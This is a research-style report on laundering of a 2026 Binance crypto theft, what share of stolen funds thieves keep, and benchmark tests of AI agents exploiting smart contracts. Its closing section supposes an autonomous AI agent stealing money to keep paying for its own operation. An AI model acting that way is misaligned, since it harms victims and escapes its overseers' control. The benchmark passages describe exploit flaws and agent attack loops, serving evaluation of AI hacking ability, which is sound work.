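By 27 November, the thieves had mixed about 5 percent of the stolen funds, or nearly 10 percent of the unfrozen funds. The amounts mixed are minimums because Elliptic counts a coin only once, when it first enters a coinjoin. The figures for 27 November come from *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

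In the week before that, they had mixed another $193 million, or about $28 million a day. At that rate, mixing the $2.35 billion that Radar Digital reported would take them around twelve more weeks. Ari Redbord of TRM told Reuters that the laundering could take months or years.

The thieves did most of their exchanging on THORChain, the decentralized exchange that Bybit's thieves had also used. Chainalysis and Elliptic estimate that more than $600 million of the stolen money had passed through it by late November. Elliptic cautions that this estimate may count some money more than once and so be too high, while the count of mixed coins is more likely to be too low.

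These exchanges seem to have cost the thieves much less than their first purchases. By 20 November, they had exchanged roughly 39,000 ether, worth $70 million, for about 1,100 bitcoin, worth between $67 million and $71 million at that week's prices. They therefore lost at most about 4 percent and perhaps nothing. TRM estimates that THORChain earned up to $1 million in fees from the thieves, which is less than 0.2 percent of $600 million. Trading in small batches is cheap, but it takes time, and the ether the thieves had not yet exchanged had lost about a fifth of its value since the start of the month.

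The Bybit thieves had converted 83 percent of their ether after 11 days, while the Binance thieves had converted only about 8 percent of their 488,000 ether after 22. More may have been exchanged in the following week, when the total on THORChain rose sharply. The reason for the slow start isn't known, but the Binance thieves had more money to move, and the FBI had published their addresses on 31 October and asked service providers, including the people who run THORChain's computers, to block them.

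THORChain did not stop the trades. It says on its website that it does not censor transactions or check who its customers are. In a video on 26 November, its co-founder Chad Barraford argued that 98 percent of its trading served people's financial freedom and that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. Redbord called the FBI's decision to single out the operators of one service "pretty extraordinary".

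The thieves had turned little of the money into cash by 20 November, according to Elliptic. It expects them to sell the mixed bitcoin to brokers in private deals over several months, as they did after the Bybit theft. White suggests that North Korea may not need cash for everything it buys. The MSMT found in 2025 that the country had used stablecoins directly in deals for military equipment and raw materials such as copper. Such payments turn stolen money into goods without an exchange or a bank, although the issuer could still freeze the stablecoins after the seller receives them.

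Even a modest share of the stolen money would matter to North Korea. Reuters calculated that the full amount is about a sixth of the country's estimated yearly output, so a tenth of the money would equal more than 1.5 percent of that output.

### The court orders

In mid-November, Binance obtained several kinds of order from the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), the financial centre where it has its global hub (Malinga, 2026, *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*).

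- A worldwide freezing order forbids the unidentified thieves to deal with assets worth up to $6.5 billion. The limit is slightly higher than any estimate of the theft.
- Proprietary injunctions apply to particular coins that Binance claims as its own, whoever holds them. Some name companies that hold stolen coins but are not accused of doing anything wrong.
- Delivery-up orders require holders to hand over what they have.

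The court allowed Binance to deliver the orders through the blockchain and to circulate a constantly updated list of the 26,000 addresses. Exchanges and issuers can check the list when coins arrive. The list does little against a service that runs no checks, and anyone can create a new address instantly.

Binance has also sent notices to the thieves' wallets by attaching messages in English, Korean and Chinese to small bitcoin transactions. The wallets held about 21,543 bitcoin, with 85 percent of it, or roughly 18,300 bitcoin, in 19 wallets. That is almost exactly the amount taken directly from Binance, so these are very probably the coins that hadn't moved since the night of the theft. Thompson reports a value of about $1.6 billion for all the wallets, but their bitcoin was worth less than $1.3 billion at the prices of 2 December. The thieves can ignore the notices, but a broker who later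 buys the coins will find it harder to claim he didn't know where they came from.

The orders have more effect on companies. Some issuers and exchanges wanted a court's permission before releasing frozen tokens, because they could otherwise face claims from others who said they owned them. One injunction therefore required 18 companies, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, to keep the tokens frozen and not to lend, exchange or mix them with other assets. It did not cover Tether, which plans to reissue its tokens directly to Binance.

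At a hearing on 1 December, the judge approved a six-week deadline for handing over the stolen assets and allowed Binance to seek enforcement in Singapore, according to Basis Desk. The deadline is 12 January 2027 if the six weeks run from the hearing. The assets will then stay separate from Binance's other money until the courts decide who owns them. Binance has already covered its customers' losses, so they don't have to wait for the outcome.

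## What share of a stolen dollar can the thief finally spend?

A thief who steals a dollar in cryptocurrency and finishes laundering it without being arrested can probably spend between 14 and 85 cents of it. The range is wide mainly because brokers buy stolen coins in private, and no public record shows what they pay.

The survival rate is the product of four shares:

Survival rate = share not frozen × share kept on conversion × share kept after brokers' fees × share not later seized

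Each share applies to what the previous step left. Conversion means swapping one cryptocurrency for another. Brokers then exchange the result for ordinary money. Later seizures are those police or courts make after the first round of freezes.

| Part | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share not frozen | 0.55 | 0.95 | Measured at Binance (low) and Bybit (high) |
| Share kept on conversion | 0.88 | 0.99 | Low value measured at Binance, high value estimated from later trades there |
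| Share kept after brokers' fees | 0.33 | 0.90 | Guesses |
| Share not later seized | 0.90 | 1.00 | Low value measured at Ronin, high value assumed |
| Survival rate | 0.14 | 0.85 | Product of the four |

The low value for conversion is pessimistic because it comes from the first hurried trades after the Binance theft, and those trades covered only a small part of the stolen money.

Brokers' fees affect the bottom of the range most. Raising the low value for the share left after those fees from 0.33 to 0.80 would lift the bottom from 14 cents to 35. Changing any one of the other low values to its high value would lift it to 25 cents at most.

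The table leaves out price changes, which can help or hurt the thief. If a thief's coins lost a quarter of their value before he sold them, as the Binance coins did in a month, the range would fall to between 11 and 63 cents.

### How much gets frozen or recovered across the industry

PeckShield counted about $488.5 million frozen or recovered in 2024, out of $3.01 billion lost to hacks and scams. In 2025, the figures were about $334.9 million out of $4.04 billion. The share frozen or recovered fell from 16 percent to 8 percent.

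The Binance freezes alone come to about a third of the $8.7 billion that TRM's figures imply for all hacks in 2026 up to 30 October. The share frozen over those ten months must be at least that high, but we can infer little from it about other thefts, because it would still be about a third if nothing else stolen that year had been frozen.

All these rates are shares of dollars, so they mostly describe the largest cases. They also mix freezes with money that thieves returned voluntarily, sometimes for a reward. The industry totals therefore don't show how often companies freeze money from a typical theft, which is the rate that matters to a thief who plans to keep everything.

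### How long laundering takes

Money from major North Korean thefts between 2022 and 2025 typically took about 45 days to move through the laundering system, according to the Chainalysis review republished by Asia Times. In the first five days, the thieves made the money harder to trace to the theft. Some of it first reached exchanges between days 6 and 10. From day 20 to day 45, more of it went to services that could convert it into cash or other assets.

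Chainalysis found that North Korean thieves use Chinese-language laundering services several times as heavily as other thieves. It thinks their laundering cycle has stayed so regular because North Korea has little access to banks and has to coordinate with particular brokers. TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft* also describes North Korea outsourcing its laundering to a network of Chinese brokers and underground banks.

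The 45-day figure is based on how coins move, so the thief may be paid earlier or later. Chainalysis warns that it can't see private sales for cash without intelligence from other sources, and that thieves leave some coins untouched for months or years.

The largest thefts also seem to take longer to cash out. Lawfare's *The World's Underground Bankers* puts the early pace of the Bybit laundering at roughly $100 million a day, enough to get through the whole theft in about 15 days, but that pace fits the swap from ether to bitcoin much better than the sale for cash. The MSMT reports that a broker in Hong Kong had helped cash out more than $100 million of the Bybit money by April 2025, about 7 percent of the total. A broker in Russia cashed out at least $60 million, only some of it from Bybit. The MSMT's chapter on laundering says only that North Korea had "likely" cashed out everything by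 September.

Some thieves wait before they start laundering. One who stole $270 million left it alone for two months, then began moving tens of millions into the mixer Tornado Cash in November 2026, according to Barrington's *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (2026). In 2022, North Korea still held about $170 million in unlaundered coins, some stolen as early as 2017, according to 38 North's *A Focus On “Cashing Out”* (2026). Chainalysis told Reuters in June 2022 that falling prices had cut the stockpile's value to about $65 million since the start of the year. Thieves have rarely lost so large a share to freezes.

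### What brokers charge

Officials have published a lot about who the brokers are but very little about what they charge. The MSMT says that a broker receives "a cut" of the stolen coins but gives no percentage. It names Wu Huihui, a Chinese trader under US sanctions, who helped a North Korean hacker sell more than $2.6 million in bitcoin. In 2020, the US Treasury sanctioned two other Chinese nationals, Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, for laundering over $100 million, according to CryptoRank. 38 North describes a network in the United Arab Emirates in which one man laundered several million dollars in 2022 and 2023. None of these accounts states the broker's commission.

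The best evidence on prices comes from advertisements. A 2026 Chainalysis report on Chinese-language laundering networks found that some services openly advertise coins from hacks and scams, sometimes at 10 to 20 percent below the normal rate. The discount compensates buyers for the risk of seizure or prosecution.

The final buyer pays that price, and the thief may receive less. If a buyer pays 85 cents for a dollar in stolen coins and the service keeps 5 cents, the thief receives 80. But the word "sometimes" suggests that many discounts are smaller. The high value of 0.90 in the table could therefore be an overestimate or an underestimate.

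The low value comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank. In February 2022 it estimated that North Korea received only a third of the stolen value in some transactions, according to *Crypto crash threatens North Korea's stolen funds* (2022) from RUSI, a defence and security think-tank in London. RUSI researcher Aaron Arnold compared selling stolen cryptocurrency to selling a stolen Van Gogh, which nobody will buy at its full value.

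This estimate may include losses from freezes and conversion as well as fees, because it compares what North Korea received with what it stole. If so, it should replace the whole calculation, and the low result would be 33 cents instead of 14. The estimate is also nearly five years old, which makes it a weaker guide to fees today. Since then, the Chinese-language networks have grown from a handful of services into an industry that took in $16.1 billion in 2025, by Chainalysis's count.

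Competition among so many brokers has probably reduced their fees. Tom Keatinge, also of RUSI, told Chainalysis that the networks grew because China limits how much money people can take out of the country. Wealthy people who want money abroad supply the cash, and criminals supply the cryptocurrency. A broker who serves both can charge each less.

An investigator quoted in CryptoSlate's *North Korea’s hackers could have laundered as much as $1.5 billion* supposed that the hackers had lost 15 percent to freezes, fees and brokers combined. That would give a much higher survival rate of 0.85, equal to the top of the range. But she called the 15 percent loss optimistic and was using it to illustrate a point, so it isn't independent support for the top of the range.

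Even researchers who interview people in the industry have little evidence of how much thieves can finally spend. *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026) draws on 25 interviews with exchanges, investigators, banks and officials. It reports that third parties may buy stolen coins from North Korea at a discount, but doesn't give the size of the discount.

One case shows why fees and seizures are hard to separate. In July 2024, Tether froze a wallet belonging to Huione, a Cambodian financial group. The wallet had received about $35 million from the DMM Bitcoin theft, more than a tenth of what the thieves took. If Huione had already paid the thieves for the coins, Huione bore the loss and the thieves kept the payment. If it had not, the thieves may have borne the loss.

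Police in Argentina seized $15 million in cash from a Russian national who had laundered part of the proceeds of a 2022 North Korean theft, according to 38 North. He also worked for other criminals, so it isn't clear whose money it was.

A thief who sells early accepts a broker's discount that covers the risk of seizure, while one who keeps the coins bears that risk himself. Multiplying a low estimate of the share left after fees by a low estimate of the share left after later seizures therefore counts some of the same risk twice. This is another reason to think that 14 cents is too low for most thieves who reach this stage.

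### What happened at Bitfinex and Ronin over the years

Two older thefts show how much can change after the first few months. In August 2016, Ilya Lichtenstein hacked the exchange Bitfinex and took nearly 120,000 bitcoin, then worth about $72 million. In March 2022, North Korean hackers took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million of a stablecoin from Ronin.

| | Bitfinex | Ronin |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | nearly 120,000 bitcoin, worth $72 million | $624 million |
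| Laundered | about 25,000 bitcoin | over $455 million sent through Tornado Cash |
| Seized | about 94,000 bitcoin, worth $3.6 billion by then, and later another $475 million | about $36 million |
| Returned to the victim | a US court cleared the return of the 94,000 bitcoin in January 2025 | unclear |

Lichtenstein moved about a fifth of the coins out of his wallet over more than five years. The rest were still there in February 2022, when US investigators found the keys in a file in his online storage account. The coins they seized were worth 50 times what the entire theft had been worth in 2016. Lichtenstein pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money in 2023, admitted the hack, and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2024.

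He kept at most 21 percent of the coins, and less after subtracting the later seizures. Replacing 0.90 with 0.21 in the last part of the table would reduce the low result from 14 cents to about 3 cents.

In dollars, though, the laundered coins may have brought in more than the whole theft was worth on the day it happened. Lichtenstein needed an average price of $2,880 for the 25,000 coins to match the theft's original value of $72 million, and bitcoin has traded above that price since late 2017. It isn't clear what he received for them or how much he spent before his arrest. If the price rises enough, the survival rate in dollars can exceed 1 even when the thief loses most of the coins.

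The Ronin thieves moved much faster. They stole about $540 million at the prices on the day of the theft. The usual figure of $624 million is higher because prices rose during the six days before anyone noticed. Within five months of the theft, the US Treasury said that more than $455 million had gone through Tornado Cash.

In September 2022, Chainalysis announced that it had helped seize more than $30 million, which it estimated was about 10 percent of the theft after adjusting for the fall in prices. The 0.90 in the table comes from that estimate. Norwegian police seized almost $6 million more the following February. By then, Sky Mavis, the company behind Ronin, had reimbursed its users. Public statements don't make clear how much of the recovered money it has received.

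Some of the Ronin money was still being moved in 2023. The MSMT found that a representative of a North Korean weapons company in Cambodia controlled accounts containing part of it and used Huione's payment service to transfer funds. The MSMT does not say how much North Korea ultimately received. Ether lost more than half its value in the three months after the theft, so the thieves may have lost more to falling prices than to all the seizures.

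Where the thieves lived and who protected them probably explain more of the difference than their skill at laundering. Lichtenstein lived in New York, where police could search his accounts and arrest him. The Ronin hackers worked for a government that protected them, and police could reach their money only when it passed through a company or country willing to cooperate.

### Does a smaller theft survive better?

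There are good reasons to expect larger thefts to be harder to launder. Ari Redbord of TRM said after the Bybit theft that such a large amount is hard to launder, according to CoinDesk's *How North Korea Launders Billions in Stolen Crypto* (2025). Chainalysis estimates that the Chinese-language networks together took in almost $44 million a day in 2025. At that rate, they would need 80 days to take in the roughly $3.5 billion that nobody had frozen after the Binance theft, even if the brokers turned away every other customer. They would need less than seven hours to take in $12 million.

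A theft of about that size took place on 21 November 2026, when an attacker used the signing key of Chainflip, a service for swapping coins between blockchains, to take about $12.6 million. The stolen coins were 133 bitcoin, 520 ether and about $4 million in the stablecoins USDC and USDT, according to EconoTimes' *Chainflip Quantifies $12.6 Million Vault Theft, Treatment Terms Unpublished* (2026).

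Token issuers could have frozen almost a third of the haul. But White reports that the attacker immediately exchanged tokens for ether and sent the proceeds through Tornado Cash. A thief can exchange $4 million almost at once, unlike the billions in stablecoins taken from Binance.

Chainflip offered the attacker 10 percent, or about $1.3 million, for returning the money. The deadline passed two days after the theft with no return announced, according to *Chainflip Hack* (Stone, 2026). An attacker who refused would end up with almost $1.8 million even at the bottom of the range, 14 cents on the dollar.

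The first two shares at Chainflip were probably close to 1, since nobody has reported a freeze and small trades barely move the price. The other two shares are unknown, and police could still find the attacker years from now, as they did with Lichtenstein.

The attacker in a theft of almost the same size, $13 million from the lending service Venus, ended up losing money. Venus had started using a monitoring system only a month before, and it stopped all movements of funds within 20 minutes, according to the Chainalysis review in Asia Times. The outcomes at Venus and Chainflip differed because of how quickly the defenders acted, and the size of the theft had little to do with it.

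Here are the best-documented cases, in order of size:

| Theft | Gross takings | Share frozen, seized or returned |
|---|---|---|
| Binance, 2026 | $6.36 billion | 45 percent |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.46 billion | 5 percent |
| Ronin, 2022 | $624 million | 6 to 10 percent |
| Bitfinex, 2016 | $72 million | at least 79 percent of the coins |
| Munchables, 2024 | $62.5 million | nearly all |
| Venus, 2025 | $13 million | all |
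| Chainflip, 2026 | $12.6 million | none reported by 27 November |

In the table, thieves kept a larger share of the larger thefts, which is the opposite of what one would expect. But seven cases can't establish a trend, and these are far from a random sample. When a thief takes $2 million and disappears, there is often nothing more to report. A theft of $13 million gets into an annual review because something unusual happened, such as a full recovery.

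The share a thief keeps can also depend more on the type of token than on the amount stolen. In February 2024, an attacker gained the power to create new tokens at PlayDapp, a blockchain gaming platform, and made about 1.79 billion of them. The MSMT attributes the theft to North Korea and values it at $290 million, one of the largest of that year. But only about 577 million tokens had been in circulation before, a third of what the attacker now held, so the attacker could not have sold them all near the old price. The share kept on conversion must have been far below the 0.88 in the table, which makes the gross value almost useless for estimating what the attacker earned.

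Thieves probably often can't sell what they take in small code exploits for its listed value, because many of these exploits yield a project's own token. A thief who steals tokens with a listed value of $50,000 will get less than $20,000 for them if the token's trading pool holds only $20,000 of other people's money.

There are hardly any data on what thieves keep from thefts below about $10 million. The MSMT lists 31 North Korean thefts in 2024, with a median of $5 million, but its table shows only the amounts stolen. Tracing firms have published detailed accounts of the money stolen from Bybit and Binance, but no survival rates for a large sample of small thefts. Such data are also missing for the 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025. Few victims of a $4,500 theft can pay for an investigation, and a stablecoin issuer can't freeze tokens that nobody has reported, so the share not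 frozen may be very high. But fees could take a larger share of small thefts, because a thief with a small sum and no contacts may have to accept whatever a broker offers.

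## What have AI agents taken in tests, and have any stolen real money?

In tests on copies of blockchains, AI agents have extracted more than half a billion dollars, nearly all of it from contracts that human thieves had already robbed. When agents searched contracts with no known flaws, they found two flaws worth $3,694 in total. A blockchain records which coins moved but not who or what decided to move them, so it is harder to establish whether an agent has stolen real money. After the Binance theft, investigators found no evidence that AI agents were directing the laundering.

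### 405 contracts that people had robbed

Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a set of test problems for AI agents, in December 2025. It contains 405 contracts that people exploited between 2020 and 2025 on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The cases come from the DeFiHackLabs collection. The researchers excluded thefts that relied on stolen keys or deception by having three AI models classify each case and reviewing disagreements by hand.

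For each problem, the researchers copied the blockchain from a chosen moment in the past and gave the agent the contract's source code and balances. The agent had a command line, tools for testing attacks and 60 minutes. It started with a million ether or BNB, the currency of BNB Smart Chain, and had to finish with at least 0.1 more. The researchers converted the gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. The result is simulated revenue, the value an agent extracts from a copy of a blockchain, where no real money moves.

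This measure is stricter than gross takings because an agent gets no credit for tokens it can't sell, whereas the $290 million figure for PlayDapp consists largely of such tokens. But the test is generous to the agent in other ways. No rival copies the attack, nobody pauses the contract and no issuer freezes the proceeds. The agent also has a million ether, worth billions of dollars. A real attacker could borrow large sums through a flash loan, but only if the whole attack fits into one transaction.

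Together, ten models solved 207 of the 405 problems, or 51 percent, and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Each model had eight tries at every problem, and the best try counted. A real thief could also practise on a copy of the target and use only the best attack.

The models may have read about many of these thefts during training, so the researchers looked separately at problems that dated from after the models' training data, meaning after 1 June 2025 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and after 1 March 2025 for the others. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 together solved 19 of these, or about 56 percent, which implies a total of about 34. The success rate was no lower than on the full set, which suggests the models were not mainly repeating attacks they remembered, though the newer problems may have been easier.

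The 19 exploits were worth at most $4.6 million, less than 1 percent of the $550.1 million. Two of them, against projects called FPC and WebKeyDAO, made up 92 percent of the $4.6 million. The other 17 averaged about $22,000.

Opus 4.5's own results were even more concentrated. It solved 13 problems and took $3.7 million, of which $3.5 million came from FPC. The other 12 averaged roughly $17,000 each. GPT-5 also solved FPC but took only $1.12 million. Opus 4.5 got more because it emptied every trading pool that held the vulnerable token.

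Xiao and colleagues concluded that AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits committed in 2025, but that share covers only the exploits in their benchmark and counts a $2,000 theft the same as a $2 million one. The agents took $4.6 million in the tests, less than 1 percent of the roughly $690 million that *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* leaves for code exploits that year. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the agents were tested on exploits from only part of the year and three blockchains. Still, the theft from Balancer alone was worth about 26 times as much as everything the agents took.

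### 2,849 contracts that nobody had robbed

Every contract in the benchmark has a flaw, so it can't measure how often an agent would find one on its own. So on 3 October 2025, Xiao and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 one try each at 2,849 contracts on BNB Smart Chain with no known flaw. Each agent found two new flaws, with a combined simulated revenue of $3,694.

One flaw was in a token that paid its holders a share of every transaction. The developers added a public calculator so holders could estimate their rewards, but forgot to mark it as read-only, so each use credited the user with extra tokens. The agent used the calculator repeatedly and sold the tokens for about $2,500. The same attack could have earned nearly $19,000 in June, when the token's trading pools held more money.

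The other flaw was in a service that lets people launch their own tokens. The service collected trading fees for the beneficiary the token's creator had named. If the creator hadn't named one, anyone could claim the fees. A real thief used this flaw four days later to take about $1,000. Xiao and colleagues describe the thief as independent but don't say whether the thief used AI.

The agents found usable flaws in two of the 2,849 contracts, or 0.07 percent, compared with more than half of the newer benchmark problems. Most of the contracts probably had no flaw worth exploiting, so the low rate doesn't mean the agents lacked skill. The benchmark, by contrast, relies heavily on human thieves, who had already found which contracts were worth attacking. Running GPT-5 once on all the contracts cost $3,476, almost as much as the two flaws were worth.

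The search also covered only contracts where large sums were unlikely. All were less than about six months old, and many had little more than the required $1,000 in their trading pools. Older and richer contracts might have yielded larger sums, though more people would already have looked for flaws in them.

### When does attack pay?

An earlier test also produced many small exploits and one huge one. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) describe A1, a system that lets a language model write an attack, run it on a copy of a blockchain and revise it after seeing what went wrong. They tested it on 36 attacks that took place between April 2021 and April 2025. Each of six models had two runs per attack, with up to five attempts per run, and the 432 runs cost $335 in total.

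In one case, a contract called sgETH let anyone become its owner. The model's first attack failed because it tried to create tokens without permission. On the second attempt, it used the ownership flaw to get permission and created tokens, but no exchange could swap them for ether. On the third, it redeemed the tokens through the project's own withdrawal contract and gained 2.36 ether, worth $3,885.

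A1 reproduced 26 of the 36 attacks for a total of $9.33 million. The attack on the exchange Uranium accounted for $8.59 million of that. The other 25 averaged about $29,000, and the median of all 26 was about $6,300. Five of the 26 brought in nothing, although Gervais and Zhou confirmed by hand that the model had found something related to the real flaw.

Human thieves sometimes took far more than A1 did from the same contracts. The original attacker took $40.8 million from Uranium, almost five times what A1 extracted. The thief who robbed a token project called SafeMoon took $8.6 million, while A1 got about $10,300. Gervais and Zhou designed A1 to find flaws and left maximising the revenue for later work. An agent's simulated revenue can therefore be low because it missed most of the money or high because the contract happened to hold a lot.

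They also calculated when it would pay to run A1 on large numbers of contracts:

Expected profit per contract = ρ × P × S × R − C

| Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | share of contracts with an exploitable flaw |
| P | chance that the analysis finishes before someone else's attack |
| S | chance that the model produces a working exploit |
| R | revenue from an exploit, capped at $20,000 |
| C | cost of analysing one contract |

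Gervais and Zhou estimate that if one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, an attacker breaks even when exploits are worth about $6,000 each. Their assumed rate is close to the one in 1,400 that Xiao and colleagues' agents later found. A rough calculation gives a similar break-even figure. Runs with o3-pro, the best of the six models, cost an average of $3.59 each, and A1 solved 63 percent of the problems in its main test set. Dividing $3.59 by 0.001 and then by 0.63 gives about $5,700.

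An attacker needs exploits worth about $6,000 to break even, and a defender needs exploits worth about $60,000. A defender's reward of 10 percent of the money at risk, the rate that several victims have offered thieves, would produce this tenfold gap. But the attacker's figure leaves out what happens after the theft. If the attacker keeps between 14 and 85 percent of the stolen money, it would need to steal between about $7,000 and $43,000 per exploit to end up with $6,000.

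The $20,000 cap keeps Uranium from deciding the result and leaves profits slim. Without it, the average revenue from A1's 26 successes would be $359,000, and almost any search would appear profitable. Gervais and Zhou write that o3-pro stays profitable when one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, even if A1 starts its analysis 30 days late. Elsewhere they put the required rate at six in a thousand, which fits their other numbers much better. After a delay of only seven days, o3-pro has a 21 percent chance of producing a working exploit for a vulnerable contract in time. If one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, the expected revenue is at most $4.20 per contract analyzed, while the analysis costs more than $6.

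Gervais and Zhou estimated P by replaying 19 of the attacks at earlier points in the blockchain's history to find when each flaw first became exploitable. If A1 starts at once, it finishes before the historical attack in 86 to 89 percent of cases. The paper's summary compares this with 6 to 21 percent after a week's delay, but only the lower range includes the chance that the model fails to find an exploit. When both figures include that chance, o3-pro's success rate falls from 46.5 percent with an immediate start to 21 percent after a week.

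These delays reflect how long human attackers took to notice the flaws. Gervais and Zhou assumed that only defenders had A1 and acknowledged that past data would no longer apply if attackers had it too. Once many attackers run such agents, most of the easy flaws may disappear within hours.

### The May 2026 update

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) ran SCONE-bench with 12 exploits dated after the training data of every model tested. By the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, could solve all 12, taking $35 million in the test. The runner-up took about $20 million.

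Much of the $35 million probably came from Truebit, where the human thief took $26.4 million in January. If Mythos Preview took about as much, Truebit made up three quarters of its total and the other 11 exploits averaged around $780,000. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only other model to solve Truebit. Its total was at most about $20 million, so it must have taken less from Truebit than the human thief did. No other model solved a problem called Makina.

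The table compares the results so far. Only the third row comes from contracts that nobody had robbed.

| Test | Contracts or cases | Solved | Simulated revenue | Average per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, all problems | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million | $2.7 million |
| SCONE-bench, after training data | about 34 | 19 | $4.6 million | $242,000 |
| Search for new flaws | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 | $1,847 |
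| A1 | 36 | 26 | $9.33 million | $359,000 |
| SCONE-bench, May 2026 | 12 | 12 | $35 million | $2.9 million |

The agents solved fewer problems in the second test, but their total rose from $4.6 million to $35 million because the average solved problem was worth 12 times as much. Some of that increase reflects better agents, and some reflects which contracts people happened to rob in early 2026, so the higher total does not mean the agents improved eightfold.

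### What the doubling times measure

Xiao and colleagues reported that simulated revenue on the 2025 problems had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. Cheng and colleagues reported a doubling time of 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since then. They compared models on the same 12 problems, so the increase came from newer models taking more from the same contracts.

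These rates can't continue for long. Gervais and Zhou put the money held in DeFi at more than $111 billion. If an agent's revenue started at $35 million and doubled every 0.7 months, it would exceed that total after about eight months. Xiao and colleagues expected the trend to level off eventually, and Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that it hadn't yet done so. But Mythos Preview had already reached the maximum number of successes on these 12 problems, so a later model can beat its score only by extracting more from each contract, up to the amount the contracts held.

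Revenue also grew much faster than the number of successes. During the first year, the agents' success rate on the newer problems rose from 2 to 56 percent, a factor of 28, while their revenue rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, a factor of 920. The rest of the revenue growth came from solving contracts that held more money and taking more from each. The success rate doubled about every two and a half months, but it can't double again because that would take it past 100 percent.

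When one contract holds most of the money, the doubling time depends heavily on when a model first solves it. Suppose a benchmark has 12 contracts, eleven holding $100,000 each and one holding $10 million. A new model comes out every two months and solves three more contracts than the last.

| Month | Problems solved | Revenue if the rich contract is solved last | Revenue if it is solved first |
|---|---|---|---|
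| 0 | 3 | $0.3 million | $10.2 million |
| 2 | 6 | $0.6 million | $10.5 million |
| 4 | 9 | $0.9 million | $10.8 million |
| 6 | 12 | $11.1 million | $11.1 million |
| Average doubling time | 3 months | just over 1 month | about 4 years |

The models improve at the same pace in both columns. Both SCONE-bench reports calculate the trend's margin of error by resampling the models' results, which doesn't capture how much the trend might change with another set of contracts. With only 12 problems and one as large as Truebit, this missing uncertainty is probably considerable.

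If the test used a new set of problems each year, the maximum score would no longer be fixed, but it would depend on how much human thieves had stolen that year. If they robbed a contract holding $200 million, the maximum would rise by $200 million even if the agents had not changed. To earn more than human code exploiters do, agents would have to find flaws that people have missed. The search of 2,849 contracts tested more directly whether they can, but it used models from 2025, which Mythos Preview clearly outperforms.

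The doubling times also don't apply to key compromises, which account for the largest thefts and which SCONE-bench and A1 both exclude. To get keys, an agent might have to break into ordinary computers, and models have become much better at that too. ExploitBench is a set of 41 repaired flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of that software in 21 cases. In ExploitGym, which has 898 repaired flaws in widely used programs, Mythos Preview succeeded using the intended flaw in 157 cases within two hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

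In both tests the researchers told the model about the flaw, and in ExploitGym they switched off some of the usual protections. The tests don't measure the ability to deceive people and stay hidden, which the Bybit attackers needed, and they don't assign a dollar value to a success. The results suggest that agents could take part in larger thefts, but they can't be used to estimate how much an agent would earn.

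### What investigators know about real thefts

A thief might use a chatbot to improve a deceptive message, have an agent find a flaw that he then exploits himself, or let the agent run the whole attack. In the most extreme case, an agent would decide to steal without anyone telling it to. Blockchain records don't show which of these happened, because a payment looks the same whether a person or a model wrote the program that sent it. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a seized computer or an AI company's records of what a customer asked its model to do.

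In the Binance case, investigators looked for signs of AI in the payment patterns. The thieves made more than 40,000 transactions in less than four days and started using a new wallet about every 25 seconds. On the Tron blockchain, they made up to 1,300 transactions in an hour. No person could do this by hand. Chainalysis had already suggested that the thieves might be using automated programs, according to 이 (2026) in *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정*.

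品傳媒's *Elliptic追蹤幣安駭款* (2026) reports that Elliptic found "no evidence" of AI agents making decisions and concluded that this was ordinary automation. The program sent preset amounts at fixed intervals and blindly retried payments that failed. New methods appeared in stages, several hours apart, and the pauses in activity were consistent with human working hours.

The blind retries are fairly good evidence that no agent was in charge of the payments, since an agent would probably have read the error and tried something else, as A1 did with sgETH. The pauses are weaker evidence, because an agent might also wait for instructions from people who were asleep. None of these signs can show whether a person or a model wrote the programs. The thieves could have asked a model to write them and then run them without any further use of AI.

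Elliptic's finding also covers only the laundering and doesn't show whether AI helped the thieves get into Binance's systems. Even if AI did help, people would have been using it, since investigators attribute the theft to TraderTraitor.

Criminals seem to be using AI more across cryptocurrency crime as a whole. TRM Labs' index of this use reached 54 out of 100 in 2026, a level TRM calls "emerging", up from about 28 in 2024, according to *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged To Enable Crypto Crime* (Faridi, 2026). The index rose by about 40 percent in the last year, which implies a score of around 39 in 2025. The score is not the percentage of crimes that involved AI. The index also covers scams, in which AI may write messages without finding any flaw in code, so it can't be used to estimate how much money agents have stolen.

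This evidence doesn't show that any agent has stolen money without a person directing it, but it can't rule that out. An agent's first theft might resemble the theft of $1,000 from the token-launching service in October 2025, a sum too small to justify the kind of investigation that followed the Binance theft.

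## How much would an agent have to steal to pay for itself?

An AI agent running on a good downloadable model would have to steal roughly $2,300 to $14,000 a month to cover its costs at 2026 prices. The median DeFi theft would cover those costs for at least three years. But an agent that can't pay next month's bill stops running, so regular small thefts would help it more than a slim chance of a record theft.

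### What the agent has to buy

An agent's largest expense is the AI model. The agent can rent processors and run a model on them, or pay for access to a model that a company runs. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the prices of these two options moved in opposite directions during 2026.

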